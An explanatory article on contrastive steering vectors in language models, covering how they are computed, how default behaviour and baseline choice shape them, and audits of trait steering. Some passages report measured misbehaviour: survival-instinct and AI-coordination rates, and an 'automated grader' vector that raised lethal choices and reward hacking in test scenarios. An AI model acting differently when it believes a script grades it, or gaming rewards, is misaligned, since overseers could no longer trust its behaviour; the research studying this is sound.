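# What contrastive steering vectors represent when a behaviour is present or absent by default

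## What is a contrastive steering vector, and what is a model's default behaviour?

A contrastive steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a language model's internal state to change its behaviour. To compute it, they run the model on examples that show a behaviour and examples that do not, average the internal state over each group, and subtract the second average from the first. Adding the vector while the model writes usually brings out the behaviour, and subtracting it usually suppresses the behaviour. It is harder to say what the vector represents, because its effect depends on the model's default behaviour, which is what the model does without steering. The subtraction does not capture that default.

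### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts each token from the ones before it. It does this through a stack of layers, often several dozen. At every layer, the model has a list of numbers for each token, called the token's activation. An activation can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. In GPT-2-XL, a 2019 model that is small by present standards, that space has 1,600 dimensions.

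Most language models are transformers, in which each layer adds what it computes to the activation it receives. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) define the residual stream as each token's activation at a layer's output, after this addition. The residual stream is a convenient place to intervene because it is a running sum. If a researcher adds a vector at layer 13, for example, it reaches all the later layers, much as if an earlier layer had added it.

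### The recipe

Take extraversion, the worked example in *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs* (2026). The positive set consists of prompts that describe the model as outgoing and energetic and ask for a lively, sociable tone. The prompts in the negative set describe it as reserved and introspective and ask for calm, concise answers. The model processes every prompt, and the researcher records one activation per prompt at a chosen layer. Averaging over each set gives two points, and the vector is the arrow from the second to the first:

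v = mean(positive) − mean(negative)

Whatever the two sets have in common drops out of the subtraction. To steer, the researcher takes the activation h that the model has computed at that layer and puts in its place

h′ = h + αv

where α is the coefficient. A positive α is meant to promote the behaviour and a negative one to suppress it, and the size of α sets the strength. The model's weights stay as they were, so setting α to zero gives back the original model.

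These two lines don't specify the token position, the layer or the size of the coefficient. In the extraversion example the activation comes from the last token of the prompt, while other versions average over all the tokens of the model's answer. Researchers usually find the layer by trial and error, and it tends to be in the middle of the model or somewhat later. The coefficient's effect depends on the length of v, so α = 2 may not have the same effect in two different experiments. Moskvoretskii and colleagues address this by rescaling v so that the coefficient is a fraction of the typical length of an activation at that layer.

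### How the method arose

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, introduced the simplest version, activation addition, which needs only one pair of prompts. They subtracted the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love" and added the difference to a model's activations as it continued the words "I hate you because". Steering changed the continuation from an insult to a declaration of love. Adding a wedding vector at the best layer of GPT-2-XL raised the share of completions with wedding-related words from about 2% to more than 90%.

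At this stage, researchers had no settled view of what to subtract. Turner and colleagues used the sentence "I do not talk about weddings constantly" as the negative prompt for one wedding vector and a blank space for another. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) subtracts the average activation over a sample of training data, rather than over a set of opposite examples. All of these vectors point towards their target, but each is measured from a different baseline.

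A vector computed from a single pair of prompts is noisy, because the prompts differ in more than the intended respect. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) therefore averaged over hundreds of pairs. (The paper is often cited as Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), after its conference version.) Both prompts in a pair contained the same multiple-choice question, but one ended with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and the other with the letter of the answer that shows its opposite. The researchers read the activation at the letter, averaged the differences between the pairs' two activations, and added the result at every token after the user's prompt. They tested seven behaviours in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 Chat, Meta's conversational model. Coefficients of +1 and −1 were enough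 to shift the answers to held-out questions, and the effects were strongest at or near layer 13 in the smaller model. Larger coefficients made the free-form text visibly worse.

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) automated most of the manual work with a pipeline that takes the name of a character trait, such as "evil", and a plain-language description, and produces a vector for it. Anthropic used these vectors to steer models, and to monitor and limit changes of character during fine-tuning. Later papers that adopted the pipeline describe its stages. First, a language model writes questions likely to bring out the trait, along with system prompts (standing instructions that precede a conversation) that either encourage or discourage it. *Persona Matters* (2026) uses five prompts in each direction and 20 questions. The model under study then answers every question under both kinds of prompt,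 and a second model, the judge, scores the answers from 0 to 100. *Neural Transparency* (2025), which generated 400 answers from a small Llama model, kept answers written under encouraging prompts only if they scored above 50, and those written under discouraging prompts only if they scored below 50. Many versions also discard incoherent text. Finally, as in earlier methods, the pipeline averages the activations over the tokens of each remaining answer, averages these results within each set, and takes the difference between the two sets.

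Because of the judge, the vector contrasts what the model wrote, regardless of what the prompts asked for. Which model writes the prompts seems to matter little. In *PERSONA* (2026), using larger models to write them improved scores on a personality benchmark only slightly. Automation has also made it practical to run the method for many traits, as in *The Assistant Axis* (2026), which starts from a list of 240.

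### Default behaviour and baseline expression

A model's default behaviour on a set of prompts is what it does without steering or special instructions. Baseline expression measures this for one trait. It is the average score of the model's answers to those prompts at α = 0, where a judge scores how strongly each answer shows the trait, usually from 0 to 100.

Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, measured how strongly two open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, express 53 traits without steering. They counted a trait as a default if it scored 70 or more unsteered and steering added little. Empathy passed in both models. For example, when a user has been isolating because being around people feels like performing, and wonders whether that is social anxiety, the models tend to answer warmly without being told to. All nine traits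 related to carrying out tasks, such as resourcefulness and collaboration, also passed, which fits the common observation that assistant models are helpful by default. Both models scored below the cut-off on sarcasm, even though one of the test questions clearly invites it by describing a person who says "I work best under pressure" while starting a task ten minutes before the deadline. Sarcasm rose when the researchers added the vector.

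The scores deserve some caution because gpt-oss-20b judged both models' answers, including its own. But Zeng and colleagues compared it with GPT-4.1-mini on a third model, and the two judges produced similar curves for the three traits checked.

A model's default behaviour depends on the model and the format of the input. Of the 19 general traits of style and disposition in the same inventory, three were defaults in Qwen3-8B and seven in gpt-oss-20b. Zeng and colleagues put each question through the model's chat template, the markup that separates the user's turn from the model's, with no system prompt. A base model, which has not been trained as an assistant, does not reliably follow system prompts, so Moskvoretskii and colleagues had to recast everything as a third-person story, with a character called Alex who finds his neighbour's wallet. The baseline expression for "evil" in a base model's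 story about Alex is therefore a different quantity from the baseline expression for "evil" in an assistant's reply to a user who asks for advice.

A model's default behaviour also depends on its instructions. For each behaviour, Panickssery and colleagues measured the average probability that the unsteered 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat gave to the matching answer across 50 questions, with and without a system prompt.

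| Behaviour | No system prompt | Prompt asking for it | Prompt asking for the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| Corrigibility (accepting correction) | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| Hallucination | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Myopic reward (less now over more later) | 0.49 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| Survival instinct | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| Sycophancy | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
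| Refusal | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.74 |

With no system prompt, the starting points range from 0.22 to 0.78, and one sentence of instruction can move a starting point by 0.3. For most of these behaviours, the starting point with no system prompt is also closer to the one under the opposing prompt than to the one under the encouraging prompt. The type of question matters too. Sycophancy looks like a fairly strong default in the table, but when the 7-billion-parameter version wrote free answers without steering, GPT-4 rated their sycophancy near the very bottom of a ten-point scale. The two figures come from models of different sizes, so the comparison is rough, but it is a good reason to name the test when calling a model sycophantic by default.

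The formula for v does not include the model's default. Both averages come from examples that somebody chose or elicited, and the model's ordinary activation may lie near the positive average, near the negative one, or near neither. According to *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024), one of the major limitations of contrastive activation addition is that it does not account for how much of the behaviour the model already shows in a given context, so the coefficient alone does not determine the result. Suppose a trait were a single coordinate, with an average of 8 in the positive set and 2 in the negative set, so that v = 6. If the model's default is 2, adding v once brings it to 8, the positive average. If its default is already 8, adding v once brings it to 14, and we can't infer from either average what the model does there.

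### Two readings of the same vector

People interpret a direction as a concept because they assume the linear representation hypothesis. The version that Elhage and colleagues popularised in 2022 is that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. The idea predates the name, since researchers found in 2013 that in word embeddings, which assign one vector to each word, the step from "king" to "queen" was roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman", as though one direction meant "female instead of male". *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi et al., 2025) traces the first work on activation steering to this hypothesis.

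*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong form of the hypothesis, on which all features are directions, from a weak form, on which some are. Some models represent the days of the week as points on a circle, which is evidence against the strong form. The weak form is hard to refute, because any counterexample can be treated as one of the features it doesn't cover. The survey also finds that a large share of the literature assumes the hypothesis to justify using linear tools, and argues that this justification is weaker where the hypothesis hasn't been tested for the model, layer, feature and data in question. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) relies only on approximate linear structure that is stable enough for interventions to work. That is a reasonable standard for a steering method, but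 a method can meet it without anyone knowing what its vector represents.

On the content reading, the vector represents the trait itself. The sycophancy vector is the model's representation of sycophancy, activations contain more or less of it, and steering changes the amount. Many papers describe steering vectors this way. *Neural Transparency* describes the persona vector as "the linear direction in activation space along which the target trait is represented", and Anthropic treats successful steering as a sign that the method has found a pattern that controls the trait. Evidence other than steering also supports this reading. Panickssery and colleagues compared their refusal vector with the activations at single tokens of an answer and found positive values at phrases such as "I cannot help" and negative values where the text named the forbidden act.

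The adjustment reading makes a weaker claim, that the vector represents only a change from one state to another. Its meaning therefore depends on the starting state, just as "two kilometres north" identifies a place only if the starting point is known. Turner and colleagues described their vector in nearly these terms in 2023, as capturing "the difference between a prompt with the target property, and a prompt without it". Yao, Li and Liu (2026) make the point formally in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. They argue that the hypothesis is a family of claims about different mathematical objects, and that contrastive methods fall under the claim that treats a feature as a displacement, an offset between two activations. Zeng and colleagues, who work with persona vectors, likewise warn that successful steering does not make a vector the unique or complete representation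 of its trait.

Most demonstrations of steering are consistent with both readings. Anthropic's work centres on evil, sycophancy and hallucination, which developers try to train out of assistants. The unsteered model therefore probably starts near the negative set, and both readings predict that adding the vector will bring the trait out. The predictions differ for a trait like empathy in Zeng and colleagues' two models. If the vector represents empathy itself, adding it should increase empathy and subtracting enough of it should leave none. If it represents only the change from a cold answer to a warm one, a model that already answers warmly has in effect made that change before steering, and the two readings no longer give the same prediction for adding the vector.

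## What does subtracting one average from another keep, and what does it lose?

Subtracting the average activation on negative examples from the average on positive examples keeps the direction and distance between the two averages but loses where they lie in activation space. Whether a model shows a behaviour by default depends on where its activations usually lie, so two models with opposite defaults can give the same vector.

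### What cancels

*Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* treats each activation as a sum of three parts. In slightly adapted notation,

h = a·f + b + n

where f is the direction of the trait and a is the amount of the trait in this example. The offset b is common to all the model's activations, and n is whatever else is particular to the example, such as its topic. If n varies randomly around zero, it averages out over many examples. The positive average is then a⁺f + b, the negative average is a⁻f + b, and

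v = (a⁺ − a⁻)f

Subtracting the offset is useful because the offset is large enough to obscure the trait. The paper averaged GPT-2-XL's activations over fantasy stories, science fiction and sports stories, and listed the vocabulary items each average pointed to most strongly. All three lists began with "unthinkable", "enormous" and "massive". After the offset was subtracted, the fantasy list began with "enchanted" and "mystical", and the sports list included "victorious" and "cheering".

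But the subtraction also removes the individual amounts and keeps only their difference, a⁺ − a⁻, so amounts of 10 and 2 give the same vector as amounts of 110 and 102. This is true even if the trait really is a single direction f, the assumption most favourable to the content reading.

The part called n disappears only if it is random. If the positive examples are all longer than the negative ones, the effect of length stays in v, however many examples there are. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) uses 200 pairs of sentences per personality trait and tries to prevent this by matching the two sentences in each pair for length, topic and syntax.

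The vector also leaves out how the examples vary around their averages. Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces*, measured this in five open-weight models, using sentences that expressed positive or negative sentiment. About a quarter of a sentence's displacement from the midpoint between the two averages, measured by squared length, lay along the line joining them. The rest isn't necessarily sentiment, since topic and wording also vary, but a vector can separate two groups well and still describe little of any one example.

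### Putting the default back

Let m0 be the average activation that goes with the model's default behaviour. We can insert it into v = m⁺ − m⁻ by subtracting it once and adding it once:

v = (m⁺ − m0) + (m0 − m⁻)

The steering vector is the sum of two steps, one from the negative average m⁻ to the default average m0 and one from m0 to the positive average m⁺. If the model shows the trait by default, m0 lies near m⁺, so the step from m⁻ to m0 makes up most of the vector. If the trait is absent by default, m0 lies near m⁻, and the step from m0 to m⁺ makes up most of it.

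Formality is one trait that researchers have steered. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, computed a formality vector from 50 pairs of prompts. The example below uses invented numbers and treats formality as a position along a single direction. Two models have the same positive and negative averages, but model A writes formally unless told otherwise and model B writes casually.

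| | m⁻ | m0 | m⁺ | m⁺ − m0 | m0 − m⁻ | v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 | 9 | 10 | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| Model B | 2 | 3 | 10 | 7 | 1 | 8 |

For model A, the vector mostly represents how casual writing differs from the model's default. For model B, it mostly represents how formal writing differs from the default. Both vectors are 8, so someone with only the vector can't tell which model is formal by default, or predict that subtracting it once would take A to 1 and B to −5. The subtraction discards this information, which a researcher could recover by keeping the two averages and measuring m0.

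Although the formula doesn't include m0, the model's own preferences can still affect v through the examples. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) computed "correct minus wrong" vectors from two groups of 80 question pairs, one where the model already favoured the correct answer and one where it favoured the wrong answer. The labels meant the same thing in both groups, but the two vectors pointed in opposing directions once projected. The "correctness" vector therefore partly represented which answer the model preferred. Questions on which the model had a stronger preference also produced longer difference vectors, so they counted for more in the average.

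### The opposite of a trait and its absence

The examples in a negative set can show the opposite of the trait or merely lack the trait, and the formula is the same in both cases. *Persona Non Grata* contrasts high with low levels of each trait. *Selective Steering* (2026) defines its negative set as prompts in which the feature is absent.

In August 2023, ojorgensen (2023), in *Understanding Counterbalanced Subtractions for Better Activation Additions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, worked through the difference for the vector that Turner and colleagues had made from "Love" and "Hate". Suppose the activation for "Love" is a love feature plus the common offset, and the activation for "Hate" is a hate feature plus the same offset. The difference is then

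v = love − hate

If hate is simply the reverse of love, v is a love vector of double length. If the model represents the two separately, adding v puts in love and takes out hate, and subtracting it does the reverse. Text can also be neither loving nor hateful, like a railway timetable. Someone who subtracted v to get that kind of indifference would be steering the model towards hatred.

The post identifies three uses of a counterbalanced subtraction, in which a second activation offsets the first. First, it removes the common offset, as subtracting any baseline does. Second, it can isolate one feature among several. The average over sports stories contains both "sports" and "story", and subtracting the average over stories of all kinds leaves "sports". After this subtraction, the vocabulary items closest to the result changed from "swirling", "clenched" and "pounding" to "applause", "scoreboard"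 and "Wembley". Third, it can introduce a feature absent from the positive examples, such as "not sports". When ojorgensen steered GPT-2 Small with fantasy minus sports on a story that began with a boy kicking a football, the continuation moved to a lake and a magical creature. These are single examples, and the post states that it offers no systematic experiment.

The mean-centring paper gives some evidence that the distinction affects behaviour. It prompted GPT-2 Small with the first halves of toxic comments and steered the continuations. A vector made from ordinary non-toxic comments reduced toxicity without making the text much more positive. A vector made from loving text reduced toxicity further and also made the text more positive. Both could be called "anti-toxicity vectors", although the second pushes towards something like the opposite of toxicity rather than just its absence.

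Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues compared the two kinds of baseline directly. For each topic, they wrote a sentence with the trait and several alternatives to that sentence. The sentence with the trait was, for example, "My usual hobbies have lost all their appeal" for depression and "I found the film wonderfully engaging" for sentiment. They kept the positive set fixed and changed what they subtracted from it. They then measured how much of the difference on new topics lay along the vector computed from the other topics, and how far a small step along that vector moved a linear readout they had trained to tell the trait from its opposite. The results below are for Google's Gemma-2-2B.

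| Trait | Example of the baseline | Share of the difference on new topics | Movement of the readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | Flourishing: "My usual hobbies fill me with excitement and delight." | 22% | 0.21–0.22 |
| Depression | Ordinary: "My usual hobbies interest me about as much as before." | 30% | 0.09 |
| Depression | Explicit absence: "My usual hobbies have not lost their ordinary appeal." | 68% | 0.03 |
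| Sentiment | Negative: "I found the film painfully dull." | 41% | 0.29–0.30 |
| Sentiment | Description: "I watched the film in the evening." | 37% | 0.06 |
| Sentiment | No opinion: "I had no strong feelings about the film." | 76% | 0.04 |

Averaged over the five models and all the traits, which also included political leaning, the readout moved by 0.294 when the baseline was the opposite and by 0.055 when it was neutral or absent. Part of this gap is expected, because the readout had learned to separate the trait from its opposite, which is the same contrast that a vector with an opposite baseline contains. But the gap also shows that "positive minus negative" and "positive minus neutral" are different directions, and that most of the second one's length lies along something other than the positive–negative axis, which may, for instance, represent having an opinion at all.

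For both traits in the table, the baseline whose vector generalised best to new topics also moved the readout least. The wording probably explains this. The explicit-absence sentence for hobbies repeats most of the depressed one and adds "not". If the same edit recurs across topics, the vector will be very consistent but may represent negation more than mood. So a vector that generalises well across topics may still fail to represent the intended trait. The estimates are imprecise, and the pattern does not hold in every model. In OLMo-3-7B, one of the other four models, the sentiment vector generalised slightly better with the negative baseline than with either neutral one.

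The choice of baseline also affects what a reversed vector can represent. *Persona Non Grata* gets its low-conscientiousness vector by reversing the high-conscientiousness one. This is reasonable because the subtraction included examples of low conscientiousness. With a neutral baseline, the reversed vector would point from conscientious text towards text unrelated to conscientiousness, and the data would include no examples of the careless character the researcher wanted.

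### The default or general text as the baseline

To find how a trait differs from the model's normal behaviour, a researcher could subtract m0 itself. In the formality example, m⁺ − m0 has a length of 1 for model A and 7 for model B. The vector now distinguishes the two models, because its length is the distance from each model's m0 to its positive average.

The drawback is that A's vector is short, but the errors in it are no smaller. Suppose each average has a random error of about 0.5, again an invented number. If the errors are independent, the difference between two averages has an error of about 0.7, the square root of the sum of their squares. That is 9% of the original vector of 8 and 10% of B's vector of 7, but 70% of A's vector of 1. A systematic difference between the sets has a similar effect. If an instruction to be formal also makes answers longer, and the extra length adds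 1 to the measured difference, length accounts for half of A's result and an eighth of B's. So when the model already shows a trait, subtracting the default removes most of the trait, and noise and side effects make up a large share of the remaining vector.

Larger samples reduce the noise in a mean difference. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues drew two separate samples from the same topic, each with only one sentence of each kind, and compared the two mean differences. Shrinking one estimate with a filter brought the two closer together. For sentiment in Gemma-2-2B, this cut their squared disagreement by 40%, which suggests that much of the original disagreement was noise. With the largest sentiment samples available, shrinking made the agreement worse in all 20 conditions they tried. However, no sample size removes the effect of an instruction that always makes answers longer.

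Another possible baseline is the average over general text, which mean-centring uses. It was attractive in 2023 because some behaviours have no obvious opposite (there is no "anti-fantasy" to subtract from fantasy), and this baseline needs only examples of the target. The mean-centring paper also applied it to function vectors, which make a model carry out a simple task such as naming a country's capital. On GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, subtracting the general average raised accuracy across six tasks from 29.2% to 45.7% at the best layer. Most of the gain came from two tasks, capitals and English-to-French translation, and the method did not help at every layer.

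General text is not the same thing as the default. If g is the average over general text, then

m⁺ − g = (m⁺ − m0) + (m0 − g)

and the last bracket contains everything that distinguishes the model's ordinary answers from ordinary text. For a base model continuing a web page, that may be little. An assistant's replies are polite, organised and addressed to a user, so a "warmth" vector measured from general text could contain a good deal of plain assistant style.

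All these choices depend on a reference point outside the positive examples. In *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026), an earlier paper by Triantafyllopoulos's group, the ten main directions in the activations of positive sentences alone captured only about 10% of the positive–negative difference in the Gemma models. The ten main directions of the positive and negative sentences together captured at least 95%. The group's later work suggests that much of what the positive examples lacked was a centre shared with the negative examples. In Gemma-2-2B, twenty directions of variation among positive reviews captured 52% of the difference in an unseen type of review when the variation was measured from the positive reviews' own average, and 78% when it was measured from a centre shared with negative reviews.

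### Two differences in one vector

Even with well-chosen baselines, the two sets can differ in more than one respect, and subtracting their averages combines those differences in one vector. *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment*, a 2026 LessWrong post, led to an unusually careful test of this. The post describes an "automated minus human" vector for Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, computed from the activations at the last token of each prompt in 270 pairs. In each pair, one prompt said that a script would check the answer and the other said that a person would evaluate it. Steering towards the automated grader made the model more willing to take violent actions in test scenarios, and steering towards the human grader made it less willing.

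A commenter pointed out that the prompts changed two things at once. The script checked whether the answer was correct, while the person judged how good it was. To separate the two, the commenter wrote four versions of each of 48 tasks: a machine checking correctness (MC), a machine rating quality (MQ), a human checking correctness (HC) and a human rating quality (HQ). Two averages then isolate the two factors:

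evaluator = [(MC − HC) + (MQ − HQ)] / 2

criterion = [(MC − MQ) + (HC − HQ)] / 2

The first direction compares machine with human on the same criterion, and the second compares correctness with quality for the same evaluator. Their sum is MC − HQ, the contrast in the original post. The commenter compared these directions, and several others, with the original vector using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.

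| Direction | Cosine with the original vector |
|---|---|
| MC − HQ, the original contrast recreated | 0.86 |
| Criterion: correctness − quality | 0.76 |
| Evaluator: machine − human | 0.66 |
| Machine − human, archiving the answer without judging it | 0.54 |
| Mechanical − warm style | 0.34 |
| Following the metric − following the user's intent | 0.28 |
| Benchmark − real-world task | 0.27 |
| A human will read the answer − no human will | −0.23 |
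| Ruthless − ethical | 0.02 |
| Grading mentioned − not mentioned | 0.00 |

The "automated grader" vector was thus a fairly even mixture of who evaluates the answer and what earns a good mark, with slightly more of the second. Its projection onto the plane containing those two directions had 87% of its length. The last row is zero because both versions of every original prompt mentioned grading, so the subtraction cancelled it.

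The commenter then removed the overlap between the two directions and steered with what was left of each. With the original vector, the frequency of a lethal choice in one scenario was 0.54 at a coefficient of −0.1 and 0.88 at +0.1. With the criterion part alone, it was 0.56 and 0.78, and with the evaluator part it was 0.72 at both coefficients. The pattern was reversed for reward hacking, measured on tasks whose grading instructions invite it. The measured gap went from 13 to 23 with the original vector and from 12 to 23 with the evaluator part, but hardly changed with the criterion part. On these figures, the two effects that the post attributed to automated grading come from different parts of the vector. The commenter described the work as rushed, and the scenario results are fragile. At ±0.3, a random vector of the same length moved the frequency of another harmful act, leaking information,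 from 0.94 to 0.48.

In the same thread, the post's team also computed the average activation for the same tasks with no statement about grading. They used this as the default, m0, and measured the step from it to each of the two graders. The two steps had similar lengths and a cosine of about 0.8, so announcing either grader moved the activation in much the same direction. The three points form a narrow triangle, with the two graders close together and the default at the far corner, whereas in the formality example the default lies between the two averages. If the two steps were equal in length, the "automated minus human" vector would be only 0.63 times as long as either of them. It would contain none of the largest change, which is from no grader to some grader.

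The team used these steps to test whether the harmful behaviour came from moving towards the automated grader or away from the human one. Steering from the human grader towards no statement did not increase harmful choices, so they concluded that moving towards the automated grader was mostly responsible. This is weaker evidence than it looks because, by the same arithmetic, a step in that direction moves only about a third as far along the automated–human line as an equally long step with the original vector. Most of the step removes the idea of a grader. The team also used a tool that translates directions into vocabulary items. The direction towards the human grader gave words such as "critic", and its reverse gave common Chinese tokens with no evident theme. "No grader mentioned" was a workable baseline for the subtraction, but the model did not seem to represent it as a state with its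 own content.

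## What happens when a model is steered toward something it already does?

Steering a language model towards a behaviour it already shows usually changes the measured behaviour very little, and sometimes weakens it. Zeng and colleagues conclude from their inventory of 53 traits that steering acts on departures from a model's defaults and has little effect on the defaults themselves. If they are right, a vector for empathy may not represent anything that an already empathetic assistant can have more of. A simpler explanation is that scores already near the top of the scale have little room to rise, whatever the vector represents.

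### The audit of 53 traits

The inventory covers 17 traits of a clinician, 19 general traits of style and disposition, 8 traits of a primary-school teacher and 9 "agentic" traits, which concern how a model carries out tasks. For each trait, Zeng and colleagues prepared 40 questions meant to give the model a chance to show it. They then computed a contrastive vector for the trait and added it at several layers with coefficients of 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5.

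They then classify a trait by its baseline expression, B, and its gain, Δ. The gain is the judge's score out of 100 at a coefficient of 2.5 minus the score at 0, averaged over all the layers tested.

- A trait is natural if B is at least 70 and Δ is at most 10.
- It is steerable if B is below 70 and Δ is at least 10, with scores tending to rise with the coefficient at one layer or more.
- It is intractable if B is below 70 and Δ is at most 10, or if the method can't produce a usable contrast at all.

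| Domain | Traits | Qwen3-8B: steerable / natural / intractable | Mean gain | gpt-oss-20b: steerable / natural / intractable | Mean gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 17 | 10 / 6 / 1 | 18.4 | 10 / 6 / 1 | 11.6 |
| General | 19 | 16 / 3 / 0 | 21.4 | 7 / 7 / 4 | 11.3 |
| Teacher | 8 | 2 / 6 / 0 | 8.1 | 1 / 7 / 0 | 3.7 |
| Agentic | 9 | 0 / 9 / 0 | 3.8 | 0 / 9 / 0 | 2.4 |

There are 18 general traits for gpt-oss-20b because the model refused to write the "evil" examples. This extraction failed, but a vector taken from a related fine-tuned model worked.

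The authors infer from the agentic row that both models have this behaviour by default, and not as "a dormant direction waiting to be activated". Among the teacher's traits, steering changed only the expressive ones (creativity in both models and passion in Qwen3-8B). The models already showed patience, gentleness and the other caring traits.

The same six clinician traits were natural in both models: empathy, noticing strain in the relationship, staying calm under strong emotion, repairing mistakes, admitting uncertainty and trustworthiness. A board-certified psychologist who had not seen the steering results marked seven of the 17 traits as desirable and ten as undesirable. All six natural traits were among the seven, so the psychologist's judgments matched the models' defaults on 16 of 17 traits. The exception was an exploratory stance, which was not natural and which the psychologist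 considered desirable only in moderation. This is one person's opinion, and labels such as "boundary-violating" and "over-pathologizing" already imply that a trait is undesirable, but the match is still fair evidence that the models' defaults resemble ordinary good practice.

The largest gains were mostly for exaggerated or unwelcome styles. In Qwen3-8B, hyperbole rose by 42 points, impoliteness by 41, rigid adherence to protocol by 39 and hallucination by 39. In gpt-oss-20b, hyperbole rose by 46, creativity by 40, excessive validation by 35 and sycophancy by 33. Steering toward a trait sometimes lowered its score. In gpt-oss-20b, humour fell by 27 points, calm under strong emotion by 15 and empathy by 8.

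### Steering with two vectors at once

Zeng and colleagues also steered Qwen3-8B toward all 171 pairs of the 19 general traits, adding both vectors at layer 20 with coefficients of 2.5. They compared each trait's score with its best score when steered alone. They called a pair constructive if both traits scored at least 50 and neither dropped by more than 20 points, dominant if one trait stayed at 50 or above while the other dropped by more than 20, and destructive if both dropped by more than 20.

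| Traits in the pair | Pairs | Constructive | Dominant | Destructive | Average sum of the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both natural | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 172 |
| One natural, one steerable | 48 | 26 | 22 | 0 | 119 |
| Both steerable | 120 | 35 | 45 | 40 | 71 |
| All pairs | 171 | 64 | 67 | 40 | |

Every destructive pair combined two steerable traits, such as anger with evil or evil with sarcasm. When a pair of one natural and one steerable trait failed, only the natural trait persisted, so the paper describes natural traits as anchors.

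That result rests on few natural traits. Of the 171 pairs, 51 include a natural trait, but Qwen3-8B had only three natural traits among the 19, so all 51 draw on the same three. It also isn't clear that the vectors for those three contributed anything. A natural trait scores high before any steering, and a pair counts as destructive only if the other vector lowers that score by more than 20 points. Steering with the partner's vector alone would show whether the default survives without the natural trait's own vector.

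The vectors in destructive pairs pointed slightly the same way on average, so they don't appear to have cancelled each other out. Their average cosine was 0.24, compared with 0.13 for constructive pairs and −0.02 for dominant ones. Adding two similar vectors makes a longer step, and the pairs may have collapsed because that step was too long.

### How much of "natural" is the scale?

A trait with a baseline above 90 can't gain 10 points, so it counts as natural under these rules before anyone computes a vector. Below 90, the 10-point cut-off is a larger share of the available room for traits with higher baselines. A trait that starts at 30 counts as steerable if it gains a seventh of the 70 points available to it. Optimism in gpt-oss-20b started at 76.0 and only just passed with a gain of 10.3 points, which was 43% of its available room.

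Zeng and colleagues provide further evidence that a trait's label depends mostly on its baseline score. They propose a quicker screen that skips steering and calls a trait natural if its unsteered score is 70 or more. It gave the same label as the full procedure for 49 of 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and 46 of 52 in gpt-oss-20b. Some of that agreement follows from the definitions, since both use the baseline. But it also means that steering at five strengths and several layers added little information beyond the unsteered scores.

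The labels also don't follow the written rules exactly. Optimism, at 76.0 and 10.3, fits none of the three definitions but is counted as steerable. Nine traits across the two models scored below 70 on the screen but were labelled "natural" after the full procedure, which contradicts the rules if the two baselines are the same. The labels are a coarse partition, as the paper says.

Other studies find the same ceiling effect. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) compares methods on several sets of concepts. Where the unsteered score was between 60 and 68, the improvements ranged from 1% to 37%, whereas on emotions they could reach several hundred per cent. The paper attributes the smaller improvements to the high starting point.

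Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, found a similar pattern in Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They used Goodfire's Auto Steer, which selects what to change using a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as sums of a few directions. The models answered 171 academic multiple-choice questions with written reasoning, and a judge scored 14 behaviours on a scale up to 5. Professional style scored 4.9 without steering, so steering could add almost nothing. Analytical, diplomatic and technical style started at about 4 or higher and barely moved. Humour and emotional language started at about 1 and typically rose to between 4 and 5.

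A ceiling does not explain all of the audit's results. A trait that starts at 75 can still rise by 25 points, so if it rises by only two or three, something else must be limiting it. A ceiling also cannot explain why humour fell by 27 points.

### A constant push in log-odds

A second possible explanation is that steering has the same underlying effect on present and absent behaviours, but the resulting change in percentage points depends on the starting probability. A vector may add a fixed amount to a behaviour's log-odds, wherever the model starts. If the behaviour has probability p, its log-odds are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 95% has about +2.9 and 5% has about −2.9.

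| Starting probability | After +2 in log-odds | Change | After −2 in log-odds | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 28% | +23 points | 0.7% | −4 points |
| 30% | 76% | +46 points | 5% | −25 points |
| 50% | 88% | +38 points | 12% | −38 points |
| 70% | 95% | +25 points | 24% | −46 points |
| 95% | 99.3% | +4 points | 72% | −23 points |

Adding this vector makes a behaviour at 5% look steerable and one at 95% look fixed. Subtracting it lowers the behaviour at 95% by 23 points, while the one at 5% has almost no room to fall. The audit's main sweep used only coefficients of zero and above, and the paper lists the lack of systematic negative coefficients as a limitation. The sweep therefore tested default behaviours only in the direction where this account predicts little change.

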